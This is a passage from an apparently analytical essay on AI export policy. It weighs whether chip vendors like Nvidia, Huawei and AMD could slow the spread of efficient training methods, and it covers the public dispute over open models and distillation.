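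The delay to GLM-5.5 also suggests that labs can hinder distillation without taking their models off the market. This may slow their followers as much as hiding another training method would.

The chip rule may help other developers by lowering rental prices. By late November the price of a B300 had fallen by 7% to $7.19 an hour, still well above the hypothetical $4 in the earlier examples. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, links the fall in Asian rental prices to the American crackdown. If data centres cut prices to replace Chinese customers, university groups and start-ups elsewhere can afford more training. But the rule could also slow small users, because they get their strongest models from the Chinese labs Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

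### Slowing the methods themselves

Vendors could publish their methods later. Suppose a vendor supplies a share v of all efficiency progress and holds each method back for D months, but somebody else publishes an equivalent after R months. In the simple model of secrecy, outsiders then fall behind by

v × (the smaller of D and R)

The table uses invented shares and a delay of 12 months.

| Who holds methods back | Share of progress | Equivalent appears after | Delay to outsiders |
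|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone | 20% | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| Nvidia alone | 20% | 12 months or more | 2.4 months |
| All American vendors and clouds | 40% | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Nearly all publishers, including Chinese ones | 80% | 12 months or more | 9.6 months |

Security researchers who find a software flaw often delay publication by about 90 days so that the maker can fix it first. A training method has no equivalent fix, so a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to build defences. A vendor would also be tempted to share the method with its largest customers during the delay. Sharing it early would give governments more time between a lab's first dangerous model and a small developer's copy, but it would put small companies at a further disadvantage.

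Restricting the support that suppliers give to individual customers would do less harm than restricting publication. A supplier could check its customers, refuse some, and record what its engineers did for the others. Safety researchers would lose little, because few of them get such help now. Competitors could suffer if the supplier used the checks as an excuse to favour the companies it prefers, so a government might have to set the criteria.

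A customer that a vendor refuses to help can hire consultants or former lab employees, read the user guide, or let AI agents do some of the tuning. Nvidia's refusal would have delayed DeepSeek by less than four months, based on the earlier upper estimate of what its help was worth. The policy has no effect on a small group that never gets help from a vendor's engineers.

A vendor could also release its code but withhold the training recipe. The two-year wait for DeepSeek's FP8 recipe suggests this could slow adoption, and NVFP4 would be even harder than FP8 to use without a recipe.

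Restricting publication would mainly hurt groups with little money. A frontier lab can repeat Nvidia's experiments, but a university group would need almost $300,000 for a dozen trillion-token runs, even at $4 per GPU-hour. Safety research would suffer too. EleutherAI used software derived from Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed to train Pythia, a family of small open models that researchers use to study how language models learn. Without good recipes, outsiders would have fewer such models and would find it harder to check whether a cheaper method makes a model less reliable.

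Withholding a training recipe works only until someone else publishes one. DeepSeek published one for FP8, and Mosaic already improves on Nvidia's recipe for NVFP4.

An agreement among labs and suppliers could address this problem by covering more of the sources. Its members might list sensitive types of methods, have an outside panel review new methods, and share them with approved safety researchers. But each vendor would gain by breaking the agreement, since free methods help sell its chips. Competition authorities might also see the agreement as a way for dominant companies to keep useful knowledge from smaller rivals. A government could exempt the agreement from competition law, but it would then have to ensure that members withheld only dangerous methods.

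Chinese developers would have little reason to join an American agreement, and the last row of the table depends on them. Members would also have to decide what to do about methods that have both harmful and harmless uses. HybridEP, for example, lowers the cost of training any mixture-of-experts model, dangerous or not, and an outside panel could not tell from the code which kind it would be used to train.

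### Whether Huawei and AMD would fill the gap

Huawei, under American sanctions since 2019, is the best test of what happens when a developer can't rely on Nvidia's chips. It sells its own AI processors, called Ascend, and has written software to train models on them. One package, MindSpeed, adapts Megatron-LM to Ascend. A developer adds one line to a Megatron program, and MindSpeed replaces the parts written for Nvidia's GPUs.

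In May 2025 Huawei described how it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It divided the experts among the chips, reduced the traffic between them and reached 30% utilisation, not far below the 34 to 40% that Ai2 reached on Nvidia B300s. Good software let Huawei use its chips fairly well, but an Ascend chip has a much lower peak speed than a B300.

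Huawei has the same reason as Nvidia to give software away. In August 2025 it said it would open-source CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. If American vendors stopped publishing, Huawei could attract developers by publishing more.

AMD maintains a version of Megatron-LM for its own GPUs. In November 2025 the American start-up Zyphra presented ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model trained entirely on AMD hardware. ZAYA1 has about eight billion parameters, so it is weaker evidence than Pangu about very large training runs. But it shows that a fairly small company can train such a model without Nvidia's chips.

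Huawei and AMD both started with Nvidia's published code. Their work shows that others can quickly adapt a method once it is public, but not that they would have invented it as soon. If Nvidia stopped publishing, both companies would keep the current version of Megatron-LM but would have to develop later improvements themselves. Huawei's work on Pangu suggests that it can develop some of these, and DeepSeek released its communication library before Nvidia had an equivalent.

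Their software would also be of limited use to someone with Nvidia GPUs, because code tuned for Ascend's circuits is hard to move to other chips. Substitutes would probably appear first for general methods that move between chips fairly easily, such as a better way to route tokens, and last for methods that depend on one vendor's hardware, such as training in NVFP4.

### The dispute over openness

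Nvidia's commercial interest favours openness, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also defended it on other grounds in July 2026. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and some American officials and labs wanted to keep Chinese models out of the country. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, Huang said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. He argued that outside researchers make open models safer by finding their weaknesses, and that the world would be more vulnerable if everyone depended on a single model.

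Huang also wanted Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos to everyone, because "open models are available anyhow". He overlooks the months between Mythos and the open models, when selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws. His point about outside inspection is stronger, although a developer cannot withdraw copies of an open model after someone finds a weakness in it.

These arguments concern finished models and apply somewhat differently to training methods. A method is less dangerous than a model in the short run because it is useless without chips, data and skill, but its benefits last longer. Outside checking is also useful for methods, as later improvements to the NVFP4 recipe show.

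Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed with Huang, saying the administration was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and might respond with sanctions. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of copying abilities from their models. Huang replied that learning from other AI systems is "fundamental to intelligence", but agreed that companies should face consequences for breaking contracts or violating privacy. They were arguing about distillation and open weights, and neither side proposed banning open training software.

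The chip rules themselves provide a better argument for tighter limits on methods, because the November threshold is fixed while efficiency improves. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a cluster of 760 H200s will do as much useful training in two years as about 6,800 do today. Barnett proposes that governments address this problem by keeping the option of restricting such research.

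BIS could instead lower the threshold every year, without controlling what people publish. To offset a ninefold improvement in training efficiency, it would have to lower the threshold to about 84 H200s. The rule would then apply to many ordinary businesses and university groups in the countries it covers, and cloud companies would have many more customers to check. At some point the burden would outweigh the benefit, and the only options left would be to slow the spread of the methods or accept that more people can train such models.
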